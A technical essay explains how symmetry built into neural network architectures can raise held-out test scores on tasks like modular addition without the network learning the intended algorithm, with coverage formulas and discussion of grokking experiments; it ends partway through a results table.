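# How Built-In Symmetry Raises Held-Out Scores Without the Intended Algorithm Being Learned

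## Symmetry, held-out tests and what it means to learn an algorithm

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process tunes until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Some networks have a symmetry built into their design, which means that certain changes to the input cannot change the output, or can change it only in a way known beforehand, whatever values the weights take. For instance, if a network receives only the sum of the prices on a shopping receipt, reordering the receipt cannot affect its output, even before training. Engineers choose such designs because many tasks have symmetries, and a network with those symmetries built in tends to need fewer examples.

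Symmetry also makes test results harder to interpret. A symmetric network can get an unseen test case right because it is a transformed copy of a training case. An ordinary test score may not show whether the network has also learned to work out the answer.

### What a held-out test measures

A held-out test checks a model on examples that were not used in its training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls splitting the data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Builders may do anything they like with the training set, and their models are then ranked by their scores on the test set.

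According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the average error on held-out items is an estimate of the expected error, meaning the average error the model would make on an endless supply of further cases from the same source. The estimate is good if the test items are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Any stronger conclusion needs further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend. None of the three conditions concerns how a model arrives at its answers, and they allow a split that puts 3 + 5 in the training set and 5 + 3 in the test set.

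Researchers often conclude from a high held-out score that a model has learned the intended algorithm, especially on small mathematical tasks where a network can reach a perfect score. Hwang and Park (2026) write in a footnote to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that the jump to perfect test accuracy signifies the model's "full recovery of the underlying algorithmic rule". Correct answers on unseen examples do rule out pure memorisation, but they don't establish that the model learned the rule, because memorisation is usually not the only alternative.

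Researchers have known for years that a network can learn a shortcut instead of the intended algorithm. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described a small set of pictures of stars and moons in which shape, the number of white pixels and position in the frame all predicted the right label. Test pictures from the same source therefore could not show which of these a network used. A standard network used position. The paper called shape the "intended solution" because humans would classify by it, but acknowledged that what counts as intended depends on who is judging.

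In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained two identical small language models to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms for table and column names, so writing a correct query seemed to require consulting the schema, which lists the real names. One model never saw a schema, in training or in the test, but still got 93.5% of the names right on unseen data. Habibi and colleagues conclude that this model lacks the "intended algorithm", a phrase they restrict to tasks where it has a clear meaning, such as retrieval or parsing, as opposed to open-ended writing. That seems right, since the model had no schema to consult. Their proposed remedy, a set of checks on the network's internal workings, is less decisive, because the model trained with schemas passed on 76% of examples and the model without them passed on 59%.

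Neither example depends on symmetry. A network that uses a symmetry has another way to answer correctly without learning the rule, and this way is easier to describe exactly.

### Groups, orbits and symmetric functions

A symmetry group is a set of reversible transformations of the input in which applying one transformation after another is always equivalent to a single transformation in the set. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the four rotations of a square, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, as an example. Two quarter turns make a half turn, and a three-quarter turn undoes a quarter turn.

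The orbit of an input is the set of everything the transformations can turn it into. Under the same four rotations, the orbit of a picture of the Mona Lisa is the picture and its three rotated copies. The members of an orbit are often different representations of the same underlying object, as *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) describes them.

A function f is invariant if transforming the input doesn't change the output, so f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. For example, the total on a receipt doesn't depend on the order of the items. A function is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, so f(g·x) = g·f(x). *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that marks which pixels of a photograph belong to an object. If the photograph shifts left, the marked region should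 shift left too.

An invariant function has a single value on each orbit, so when training fixes the output for one member of an orbit, it also fixes the output for every other member, including those not in the training set. An equivariant function's outputs differ across the orbit, but any one of them determines the rest.

Whether a symmetry is correct depends on the task. A slide of human tissue may go under the microscope either way up, so a program that reads such slides can treat mirror images as equivalent. A program that reads road signs can't, because reflecting a sign may change its meaning. In arithmetic, swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum but reverses the sign of their difference, so addition is invariant to the swap and subtraction is equivariant.

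### How an architecture acquires a symmetry

The most familiar way to build in symmetry is to use the same weights in many places. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, so shifting the picture shifts the layer's output by the same amount. *Geometric Deep Learning* shows that, on a grid whose opposite edges are joined, a linear layer has this property exactly when its weights repeat in this pattern. *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing* (2017) had earlier extended the idea from shifts to any discrete group, with a scheme for deciding which weights must be equal.

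Another way to build in symmetry is for a network for sets to apply one function ψ to each element separately, sum the results and apply another function φ to the sum. The output φ(ψ(x₁) + … + ψ(xₙ)) cannot depend on the order of the elements, because the sum doesn't. Graph networks, which work on nodes joined by links, do this locally. Every node uses the same rule to combine its own features with an unordered collection of its neighbours' features, so renumbering the nodes only renumbers the outputs.

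Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It scores every element of the input against the others and mixes their contents according to the scores. If the elements carry no information about their positions, reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves this symmetry for a single layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result by induction to a whole transformer. Many language models, however, use a causal mask, which lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that such a mask indirectly introduces position information and so breaks the symmetry.

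A symmetric score at the end of the network has the same effect for pairs. Suppose one encoder turns two inputs into lists of numbers u and v, and the output depends only on their dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ and so on. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the output, since u·v = v·u. Putting a learned table of weights M between the two lists can break this guarantee, because the score uᵀMv is the same in both orders for all inputs only if M is symmetric.

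### Built-in symmetry, transformed copies and learned symmetry

In all these designs, the symmetry holds for every setting of the weights and every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Training can also produce an exact or approximate symmetry.

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the examples, each with its correctly transformed answer. This encourages the model to learn the symmetry but doesn't guarantee it. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) treats augmentation and symmetric architectures together because both usually rest on the unstated assumption that the transformed copies are about as likely to occur as the originals. That is true of baseballs, which appear in photographs at every angle, but not of coffee mugs or handwritten digits, which are mostly upright. Rotating the digits also makes a 6 much harder to tell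 from a 9.

That assumption affects how to interpret test scores. If every object in a dataset appears in only one standard orientation, no test item is a rotated copy of a training item, so rotational symmetry cannot raise the score by letting a model reuse answers it stored for training items. Lawrence and colleagues found that several widely used collections of molecules and 3D shapes nearly meet this condition. Symmetric methods still helped on some of them, so at least part of the benefit there must have another source.

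A network can also pick up a symmetry from ordinary data, without added copies or a special design. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on operations such as addition on a 100-hour clock and checked how often the outputs for (a, b) and (b, a) agreed. For pairs of numbers seen in training, agreement rose until it was nearly complete. For pairs involving a number left out of training, agreement fell early and never recovered, though it stayed above chance. They conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, the rule that a + b = b + a, but not a robust one. An architecture with the symmetry built in would have given matching outputs for every pair, including those with unseen numbers. Kvinge and colleagues also warn that any model with all the answers right will pass this check, "even if it is simply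 a look-up table".

Hwang and Park penalize a network during training whenever its outputs violate a known regularity of the task. With this penalty, their networks reached perfect test accuracy in fewer steps.

Building in symmetry is still legitimate when the symmetry matches the task, because it gives the network true information about the task and can substitute for data. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tries to estimate how much data it replaces. The paper calls the direction of its result only "probable", but a comparison with networks built around the wrong group supports that direction. The estimate is, if anything, low, because the task had both rotation and reflection symmetry and the architecture used only the rotations.

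### Stored answers and a procedure that adds

Suppose a training set of sums of whole numbers below 100 contains 17 + 48 = 65 but not 48 + 17. One machine stores the training sums in a table and looks up each pair in either order. Another adds column by column, carrying when needed. Both output 65 for the unseen pair 48 + 17. If the training set contains neither 23 + 59 nor 59 + 23, the adding machine still outputs 82, but the first machine has no table entry for the pair and can only guess.

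Adding is the intended algorithm here, the procedure the test-makers hoped to detect. The table with its swapping rule does contain some real knowledge of addition, since a + b = b + a lets one stored sum answer two questions. But its success on 48 + 17 is no evidence that it adds. The fraction of all sums used for training determines how often a random split holds out a sum whose swapped version is in the training set.

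Trained networks do behave like the table. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on sequences of facts such as "ab = c", where the letters stand for elements of a small algebraic system and change their meaning from one sequence to the next. When the network has to complete "xy =" and the sequence contains "yx = z" but not the value of xy, it copies z. The researchers traced the copying to one component of the network, which does no algebra. More than 97% of the time, this component boosts the answer it has located, even in systems where order matters and the swapped answer is wrong.

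With 200 facts in view, about 90% of the questions could be answered by copying, so a high score on ordinary sequences would have shown little beyond copying. Todd and colleagues therefore built test sequences in which the final fact did not appear earlier in either order. Accuracy on long sequences remained nearly perfect. Besides copying, the network had learned methods that did not need a stored answer, including recognising the identity element (which leaves its partner unchanged) and ruling out answers that other facts had already used.

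An architecture can do the addition itself, as well as carry an answer from one order of a pair to the other. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports on a table of stored sums that scored at chance on held-out pairs. Averaging its outputs over all pairs with the same answer raised its score to 100%. The table still had not learned to add; the averaging step did the addition by grouping the pairs by their sums.

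A machine that has learned a procedure may still have learned the wrong one. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained machines on short inputs for tasks such as reversing a sequence or adding binary numbers, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. For each task, the paper works out how large inputs must get to cover every situation that can arise in the correct procedure. This size is 2 for reversal and 9 for binary addition. All 72 machines fitted their training data, but none of those trained only on inputs below that size succeeded on the long ones. The paper calls one such failure a "quus", the philosopher Saul Kripke's word for an operation that matches "plus" on every sum done so far but differs from it on later ones.

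A network does not necessarily learn a shortcut just because one is available, though. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes between the solutions a symmetry permits, those an architecture can realise and those training produces. In its clearest experiment, the theory identified twelve additional places where the architecture could have produced a shortcut, but training produced none. We therefore have to measure which kind of solution a particular network has learned.

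Symmetry-driven generalization is held-out accuracy that follows from the symmetry and the stored training answers, as with the table on 48 + 17. Mechanism-driven generalization is held-out accuracy that comes from a learned procedure, which also works on items like 23 + 59 that have no transformed copy in the training set. A single score can contain both. If a symmetric network gets 95% of its held-out items right, that score doesn't show how much of the accuracy the symmetry and the stored answers would have produced without a learned procedure.

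## How a symmetric model answers unseen cases from stored answers

### From one fitted example to a whole orbit

Suppose a network f is invariant to a group of transformations, and the correct answer y is invariant to them too. If training makes the network right on one input x, then for every transformation g in the group

f(g·x) = f(x) = y(x) = y(g·x).

The network is correct on g·x, even if g·x was never in the training set, because the architecture guarantees that f(g·x) = f(x), training gives f(x) = y(x), and the task guarantees that y(x) = y(g·x). This holds however the network computes f(x), even if it only looks up a stored answer.

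The equivariant version is almost the same: f(g·x) = g·f(x) = g·y(x) = y(g·x). For example, if a subtraction network's architecture guarantees f(b, a) = −f(a, b) and the network has fitted 48 − 17 = 31, the network must output −31 for 17 − 48.

The earlier table of sums with its swapping rule is a symmetric lookup, a baseline that answers a held-out item from storage if the item's orbit contains a training item, and otherwise guesses. A simple way to program one is to convert every input to a canonical form, one standard representative chosen for each orbit. For sums, the canonical form could put the smaller number first, so that 48 + 17 and 17 + 48 share one table entry. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) analyses neural networks that receive only canonical forms, and networks that average their outputs over all the transformations in a group. Both designs are exactly invariant, so the derivation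 above applies to both.

### Covered and new test items

A covered test item is a held-out item whose orbit contains at least one training item. A new test item is a held-out item whose orbit contains none. If c is the share of test items that are covered, then

accuracy = c × (accuracy on covered items) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on new items).

The overall score is a weighted average of the accuracy on covered items and the accuracy on new items. *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets* (Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev, 2019) also uses this average for graphs. If an exactly symmetric network has fitted its training set and the task has the same symmetry, its accuracy on covered items must be 100%. The overall score is then at least c, the share of held-out items that are covered, and the accuracy on new items is (overall score − c) / (1 − c). An overall score of 95% corresponds to 93%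 on new items if c is 30%, but to only 50% if c is 90%.

In a dataset that contains whole orbits, c depends only on the size of the orbits and the share of the data used for training. Suppose every orbit has m members and a random split puts each item into the training set with probability α. A test item has m − 1 other members in its orbit, and all of them miss the training set with probability (1 − α)^(m−1). So the item is covered with probability

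c = 1 − (1 − α)^(m−1).

A split that fixes the exact number of training items gives nearly the same result when the dataset is large.

| Orbit size m | Example | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Swapping two inputs | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Quarter turns of a picture | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | Quarter turns and mirror images of a picture | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
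| 24 | Orderings of four different objects | 0.91 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With orbits of eight and 30% of the data used for training, only about 820 of every 10,000 test items have no symmetric equivalent in the training set. A symmetric lookup therefore scores at least 92%, and a network can score highly even if it fails on all 820.

The case m = 2 and α = 0.5 occurs in practice. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses all 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 96, with 4,704 for training and 4,705 for testing. The paper calls this a "disjoint-pair" split, meant to prevent memorisation of pairs. No ordered pair is in both sets, but about half of the test pairs have their swapped version in the training set. The paper's networks read sums as text, which doesn't by itself guarantee the same answer for both orders. If the networks did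 reuse the answer from one order for the other, we couldn't tell from the overall score.

### Addition modulo 113

Modular addition is the standard small task for studying how networks come to generalize. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers train the network on part of the complete table of sums and test it on the rest. Researchers use the task mainly to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on held-out data only much later.

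There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. In 113 of them the two numbers are equal, so swapping them changes nothing and each pair is alone in its orbit. The other 12,656 form 6,328 mirror pairs, such as (17, 48) and (48, 17).

Using 30% of the table for training gives 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. A test pair with equal numbers is always new because it is its own mirror image. A test pair with unequal numbers has its mirror image in the training set with probability 0.30. Unequal pairs make up 99.1% of the table, so c, the share of test pairs whose mirror image is in the training set, is 0.991 × 0.30, or 29.7% (about 2,660 test pairs).

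A symmetric lookup gets all of those right. It guesses on the other 70.3% and is right once in 113 times, which adds 0.6 percentage points. It scores about 30.4% in total, whereas a lookup table without the swapping rule scores 0.9%, the same as chance.

A swap-symmetric network that scores 99% on this split must be right on about 98.6% of the new pairs, so its accuracy can't come from mirror images alone. Swap symmetry is more likely to make a score misleading when the score is in the middle of the range or the training share is large. With a training share of 80%, the symmetric lookup already scores about 79%.

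*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports accuracy separately for covered and new pairs. A small transformer was trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 113. The formula predicts about 2,025 covered pairs among the 10,216 held-out ones, and the paper's splits had between 2,023 and 2,083. When the transformer first got every training pair right, its median accuracy over several runs was 28% on covered pairs and 0.06% on new ones. These figures imply an overall held-out accuracy of about 5.6%, which is six times chance and comes almost entirely from mirror images.

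### When the architecture does the arithmetic

Addition has more symmetries than the swap. Raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. Call this the trade rule. An architecture with the trade rule built in satisfies

f(a + 1, b − 1) = f(a, b),

with all arithmetic modulo 113. Its orbits are the sets of pairs with the same sum, so there are 113 orbits of 113 pairs each, and one training example for each sum fixes the whole table. A random 5% of the pairs is enough to cover 99.7% of the test set. The averaging step in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* amounts to adding the trade rule to a table of stored sums.

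Addition also has an equivariance. Raising one number by 1 raises the answer by 1, which gives the step rule

f(a + 1, b) = f(a, b) + 1.

Now suppose an architecture has both rules. Applying the trade rule b times gives f(a, b) = f(a + b, 0). Applying the step rule a + b times gives f(a + b, 0) = f(0, 0) + a + b. Therefore

f(a, b) = f(0, 0) + a + b,

and the only thing left to learn is the value of f(0, 0). The single example 17 + 48 = 65 shows that it is 0, which settles the other 12,768 answers.

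| Symmetry built in | Orbits | Smallest training set that fixes every answer | Test pairs covered at a 30% training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,769 | 12,769 pairs | 0% |
| Swap | 6,441 | 6,441 pairs | 29.7% |
| Trade rule | 113 | 113 pairs | practically 100% |
| Trade rule and step rule | 1 | 1 pair | 100% |

A network with both rules already computes a + b plus an unknown constant before training, and training only picks that constant from 113 possibilities, so it would be odd to say that the network had learned to add. With the trade rule alone, training does somewhat more, because it has to attach an answer to each of the 113 groups of pairs. But the architecture already fixes the groups, and the network would learn 113 randomly assigned colours just as easily as the 113 answers.

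The finished system adds correctly, so someone who only needs sums has no reason to care whether that ability came from training or from the design. But a researcher who wants to know whether networks can discover addition from examples learns nothing from the score, because the designers built addition into the system. Scoring covered and new items separately doesn't help either, because with a single orbit every test item is covered.

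Changing the task to subtraction does show the difference. With both rules built in, the network can only compute a + b plus a constant, which equals a − b on exactly 113 of the 12,769 pairs. Its accuracy on subtraction therefore cannot exceed 0.9%, however much it trains.

An architecture can also have a built-in addition that is different from the one in the task. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) uses a network for addition modulo 113 that represents each number by a trainable list of 128 values and adds the two lists element by element. This guarantees only the swap symmetry. The architecture doesn't constrain the values in the lists, so the lists for 17 and 48 need not add up to the same total as the lists for 18 and 47, and the network still has to learn which pairs have the same answer.

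### Where the effect fails

The derivation holds only if the correct answers have the same symmetry as the network. In subtraction modulo 113, swapping the two numbers changes the answer unless they are equal. A swap-invariant network that has fitted 48 − 17 = 31 must also output 31 for 17 − 48, where the correct answer is 82. Its accuracy on covered items is 0%, and even if it trains on the whole table, it can be right on at most 6,441 pairs, or 50.4%.

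*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* tested this kind of mismatch on points in a ring whose labels alternate with the angle. One network averaged its outputs over the correct rotations, and another averaged over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle. As the number of rotations grew, the amount of data needed rose faster for the wrong-angle network, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The wrong-angle network also appeared to do worse than a network with no built-in symmetry, but that comparison is too uncertain to rely on.

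Approximate symmetry weakens the effect without removing it. A classifier scores every possible answer and picks the highest. If a transformation changes each score by less than half the gap between the top two scores, the answer stays the same. Otherwise, it may change. The transformer that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained has no exact swap symmetry, but it represents a number the same way in either position, which makes it easy to reuse the answer for the same pair in the opposite order.

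At the first full fit it did so only some of the time, which is why the score was 28%. On the smaller table for addition modulo 61, with 33% of the pairs used for training, the transfer soon became much more reliable. In eight of ten runs, the network got 90% of the covered pairs right after 240 to 520 training steps, while accuracy on new pairs typically took about 1,800 steps to reach 10%. A network without built-in symmetry can therefore train for a long time while nearly all of its correct held-out answers come from mirror images.

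The effect also requires the network to have fitted the training items. Under exact symmetry, if f(x) is wrong, f(g·x) is wrong too. In the example with a 30% training share, a swap-symmetric network that is right on 90% of its training pairs will be right on about 90% of the covered held-out pairs, and the contribution from mirror images falls from 29.7 to about 26.7 percentage points. If the network fits a wrong training label, the error spreads to the rest of that item's orbit.

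### What theory proves about the savings in data

Several theorems work out how much data a built-in symmetry saves. They mostly concern simpler models than neural networks.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, gave what they believe to be the first proof that the benefit of built-in symmetry is greater than zero. Earlier work had mostly lowered the upper bound on the error of symmetric models, which leaves open the possibility that an ordinary model does just as well in practice. Elesedy and Zaidi split any predictor f into its average over the group and a remainder that averages to zero over the group. If the correct answer is invariant, and x and g·x are equally likely to occur, then replacing f by its average lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the remainder. Under these conditions, averaging a model's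 predictions over transformed copies of a test item therefore can't raise the model's expected error.

For linear models they calculated the size of the gain. Take a linear predictor with d inputs, fitted by least squares to n examples, where n is greater than d + 1. The inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and the answers contain noise with variance σ². Making the fitted predictor invariant then lowers the expected error by

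σ² × k / (n − d − 1),

where k is the number of independent directions in which a linear predictor can violate the symmetry. Suppose d = 10 and n = 31. If the answer doesn't depend on the order of the ten inputs, an invariant predictor has to give them all the same weight. This rules out nine of the ten directions, and the gain is 0.45σ². If the answer is merely unaffected by reversing the sign of one input, k is 1 and the gain is 0.05σ².

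The formula depends on how much freedom the symmetry removes, not on the number of possible input orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten inputs. Without noise, the gain here is zero because 31 examples already determine a linear predictor with ten inputs. With fewer examples than inputs, symmetry can help even without noise. Elesedy and Zaidi also proved an equivariant version, in which k counts the directions that equivariance rules out.

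*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extended this line of work to kernel methods, which base a prediction on how similar the new input is to each training example. Here |G|, the number of transformations in the group, does appear. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) studied functions that are invariant to a group of reorderings of their inputs. It proved that an invariant kernel method with n examples has the same error bound as an ordinary method with n/ν examples, where ν falls towards 1/|G| as n grows. The reduction in examples needed therefore approaches a factor of |G| only when there is enough data. Bietti and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which the number of inputs grows along with the number of examples. In that setting, a very large group may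 reduce the number of examples needed by much less than its size suggests.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, covered a much wider range of groups and input spaces. For a finite group, n examples reduce the error as much as n × |G| examples would without the symmetry. For a continuous group, such as all rotations about an axis, the symmetry also lowers the dimension of the problem. The error shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where s measures how smooth the function is and d is the dimension that remains once all the members of an orbit count as one point. If a function on a sphere depends only on latitude, d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the error shrinks like n^(−4/5) instead of n^(−2/3). Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

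In these continuous settings, a test item is almost never an exact transformed copy of a training item, so c is zero by the strict definition. The saving arises because a training example also improves predictions near its transformed copies. This resembles a symmetric lookup that also accepts near matches. The theorems bound the error but don't show whether a model has found a general procedure.

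There is little direct evidence that the predicted factor holds for neural networks. In the ring task from *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, with a group of 12 rotations, the symmetric network reached 80% accuracy with 400 examples and the ordinary network needed 6,400, which is 16 times as many and not far from the predicted 12. But in a repeat with new random seeds, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples. The paper's estimate of how the saving grows with group size is compatible with no growth once it allows for variation between training runs.

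Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested a transformer that had to learn the swap symmetry. For addition modulo 61, they compared a random split with one that kept each pair and its mirror image on the same side. The random split had 1,227 training pairs and the other had 2,046, but both contained about 1,040 orbits (distinct pairs, ignoring order). Accuracy on new pairs reached 10% after about 1,800 steps with the random split and 1,900 with the other, though it then rose more slowly with the second split. The number of orbits in the training set therefore seems to be a better predictor of when generalization starts than the number of examples.

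Most of these theorems assume that x and g·x are equally likely, which is true by construction in a complete addition table but not in every dataset. Tahmasebi and Jegelka assume uniformly distributed inputs for simplicity and state that their results also hold without uniformity, but Elesedy and Zaidi's proof depends on x and g·x being equally likely.

Lawrence and colleagues analyzed linear regression when the correct answer depends only on an invariant feature, but a feature that isn't invariant correlates strongly with it. An ordinary model can use the correlated feature as an additional clue, while an invariant model has to ignore it. Averaging a fitted model over the group at test time can then raise the error, in extreme cases without limit, even though the correct answer is perfectly invariant. Building the invariance in before fitting, which in a linear model is equivalent to training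 on every transformed copy, still helps when there are more examples than input variables but can do harm when there are fewer.

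## Swapping the two inputs: modular arithmetic

### The standard experiment

The usual design, which trains a network on part of an operation's table and tests it on the rest, comes from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*. They used a small transformer and mostly the numbers 0 to 96. Each number was an abstract symbol with no visible digits, so the network had to learn from the equations alone how 17 relates to 18.

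Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. This delayed rise is called grokking. It is most pronounced when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalize. For one operation, when the training share was around 25 to 30%, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

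Whether a network groks depends on the training settings, especially weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied weight decay for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, on addition modulo 97. With the weakest setting, none of three runs grokked in 400,000 steps. With weight decay 100 times stronger, all three did, on average about 25,000 steps after fitting the training data. Doubling that stopped the network from fitting even the training data. The size of the updates also matters. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, could trigger grokking after several hundred thousand unproductive steps by making the updates larger relative to the weights. A network can therefore keep its pre-grokking score for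 most of a training run, and that becomes its final score if training stops too early.

Power and colleagues found that their network never generalised on some operations. On x³ + xy² + y, it failed even when trained on 95% of the table, and they concluded that it had effectively just memorised the training data. The memorisation is easy to see from the low score because swapping x and y usually changes the answer for this operation. If the order didn't matter, a lookup table that stored 95% of the entries and treated (x, y) and (y, x) as the same would score 94% on the held-out entries, so a network that had learned only the swap would seem close to success.

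### Which networks have the swap built in

The simplest exactly symmetric network in this literature comes from Google's PAIR group. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained it on addition modulo 67. Its formula is

output = ReLU(a·W_in + b·W_in)·W_out.

Here a and b are one-hot vectors, lists of 67 entries with a 1 marking the number and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a one-hot vector by W_in picks out the 24 weights for that number. The network adds the two lists of 24, replaces negative entries with zero (the ReLU step) and compares the result with a stored list for each possible answer. Both numbers go through the same W_in, so swapping them only reorders a sum, and the output stays the same for every setting of the 3,216 weights.

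This symmetry isn't enough to make the network generalize. When Pearce and colleagues trained the network directly in this form, it never generalized, even with weight decay. It did so only when they wrote at least one of the two weight tables as a product of two others. Both versions are exactly symmetric, so the symmetry cannot explain the difference.

The MLP that Manir and Rupa trained is symmetric for the same reason. It looks up a learned list of values for each number and adds the two lists before doing anything else.

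A transformer also uses the same list for a number in either place, but it normally adds a code for the position. Power and colleagues say that a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function "by ignoring positional embedding". In a one-layer transformer that reads its answer above the equals sign, doing so would give exact symmetry. Their network had two layers and a causal mask, so it would also have to learn to disregard the position information from the mask.

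They offer this as a partial explanation for another finding, that symmetric operations tend to need less data than similar asymmetric ones. For example, x² + xy + y² needs less than x² + xy + y² + x. A simple count is consistent with this. A random 30% of the table includes about 51% of all pairs of different numbers in at least one order, so a network that treats both orders alike effectively has the answers for about half of the table.

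Other networks have no built-in swap symmetry. For arithmetic modulo P, an MLP often receives the two one-hot vectors joined into a single list of 2P entries, so 17 in first place uses different weights from 17 in second place. Before training, such a network connects 17 + 48 with 48 + 17 no more than with an unrelated sum. It can still learn that the order doesn't matter, but only from the data.

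### The plateau before grokking

If an exactly symmetric network has fitted its training set, its test accuracy is at least the share of test pairs that are covered. Manir and Rupa's main run shows this, though they interpret it differently. They trained an MLP on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs. It got all the training pairs right by step 1,000, but its test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps and passed 99% at step 33,000.

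With 97 possible answers, chance is about 1%, so the 19.9% that Manir and Rupa describe as "near chance" is well above it. The swap alone would produce a plateau of 19.8%, because 96 in 97 test pairs consist of two different numbers, and a fifth of those have their mirror image in the training set. The network was thus getting almost no pairs right unless it had trained on their mirror images.

After grokking, the same network scored 99.35%, which works out to 99.2% on new pairs. The swap cannot explain that, because the network has no stored answer for a new pair in either order. Something else must have developed during training, and Pearce and colleagues traced it to periodic patterns in the weights of their own symmetric network.

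Commenters on Quintin Pope's *Hypothesis* (2022), an AI Alignment Forum post about why networks come to prefer general solutions, had noticed the same kind of plateau four years earlier. One commenter, Rohin Shah, suggested that once grokking was under way, a much higher learning rate (the size of each training step) should speed it up in proportion. Another, Tom Lieberum, tried this on modular addition, taking step 300 as the start of grokking. Raising the learning rate tenfold shortened the grokking stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, and Shah took the result as fairly strong support.

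Lieberum then pointed out that test accuracy had begun to rise while training accuracy was still rising, and wondered whether x + y was in the training set and y + x in the test set. Shah noticed that test accuracy was almost 0.5 when training accuracy reached 1, which is about the score to expect "if you understood commutativity but nothing else". This fits a training set of about half the table, since about half of the test sums would then have their mirror image in it. On this reading, grokking itself began around step 1,500, and the earlier rise came from test sums whose mirror images were in the training set.

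Lieberum repeated the experiment on two tasks where swapping the inputs usually changes the answer. The first used S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network has to predict the result of one rearrangement followed by another, and only 840 of the 14,400 ordered pairs (5.8%) give the same result in both orders. Raising the learning rate never helped on this task. On the second task, modular division, a fivefold rate worked very well from the beginning but destroyed the progress if Lieberum introduced it once grokking had arguably started. Shah gave up the idea that one can simply raise the learning rate tenfold once grokking starts. These were informal runs, and the tasks differ in difficulty, so the missing symmetry may not be the reason the speed-up failed. But the discussion shows how a rise in the held-out score caused by mirror images can be mistaken for the start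 of grokking.

In the division run from Power and colleagues with a training share of 50%, test accuracy stayed near 1% for a very long time. A swap-symmetric network on addition could not have produced such a curve, because it would have scored at least 49% as soon as it had fitted the training data.

A transformer with position codes has no such guaranteed minimum. Lyle and colleagues trained such transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. They note in an appendix that a network that treats its inputs symmetrically, but has learned nothing else that generalizes, would score about 20% on held-out pairs. Some of their networks scored below that before grokking, which they call intriguing. Almost all of their networks had fitted the training data by then, so those below 20% must have been getting some mirror images wrong.

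### What intermediate scores imply about new pairs

In *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2024) report several runs that ended between failure and success. They trained a transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 with a random split, and counted a run as grokked if it passed 99% within 100,000 steps. The first three columns of the table give their results for runs that did not grok. The last two columns follow from the formulas for covered and new items, assuming the network got every covered pair right.

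| Operation (mod 97) | Training pairs, of 9,409 | Final test accuracy | Covered test pairs | Implied accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3,000 | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3% |
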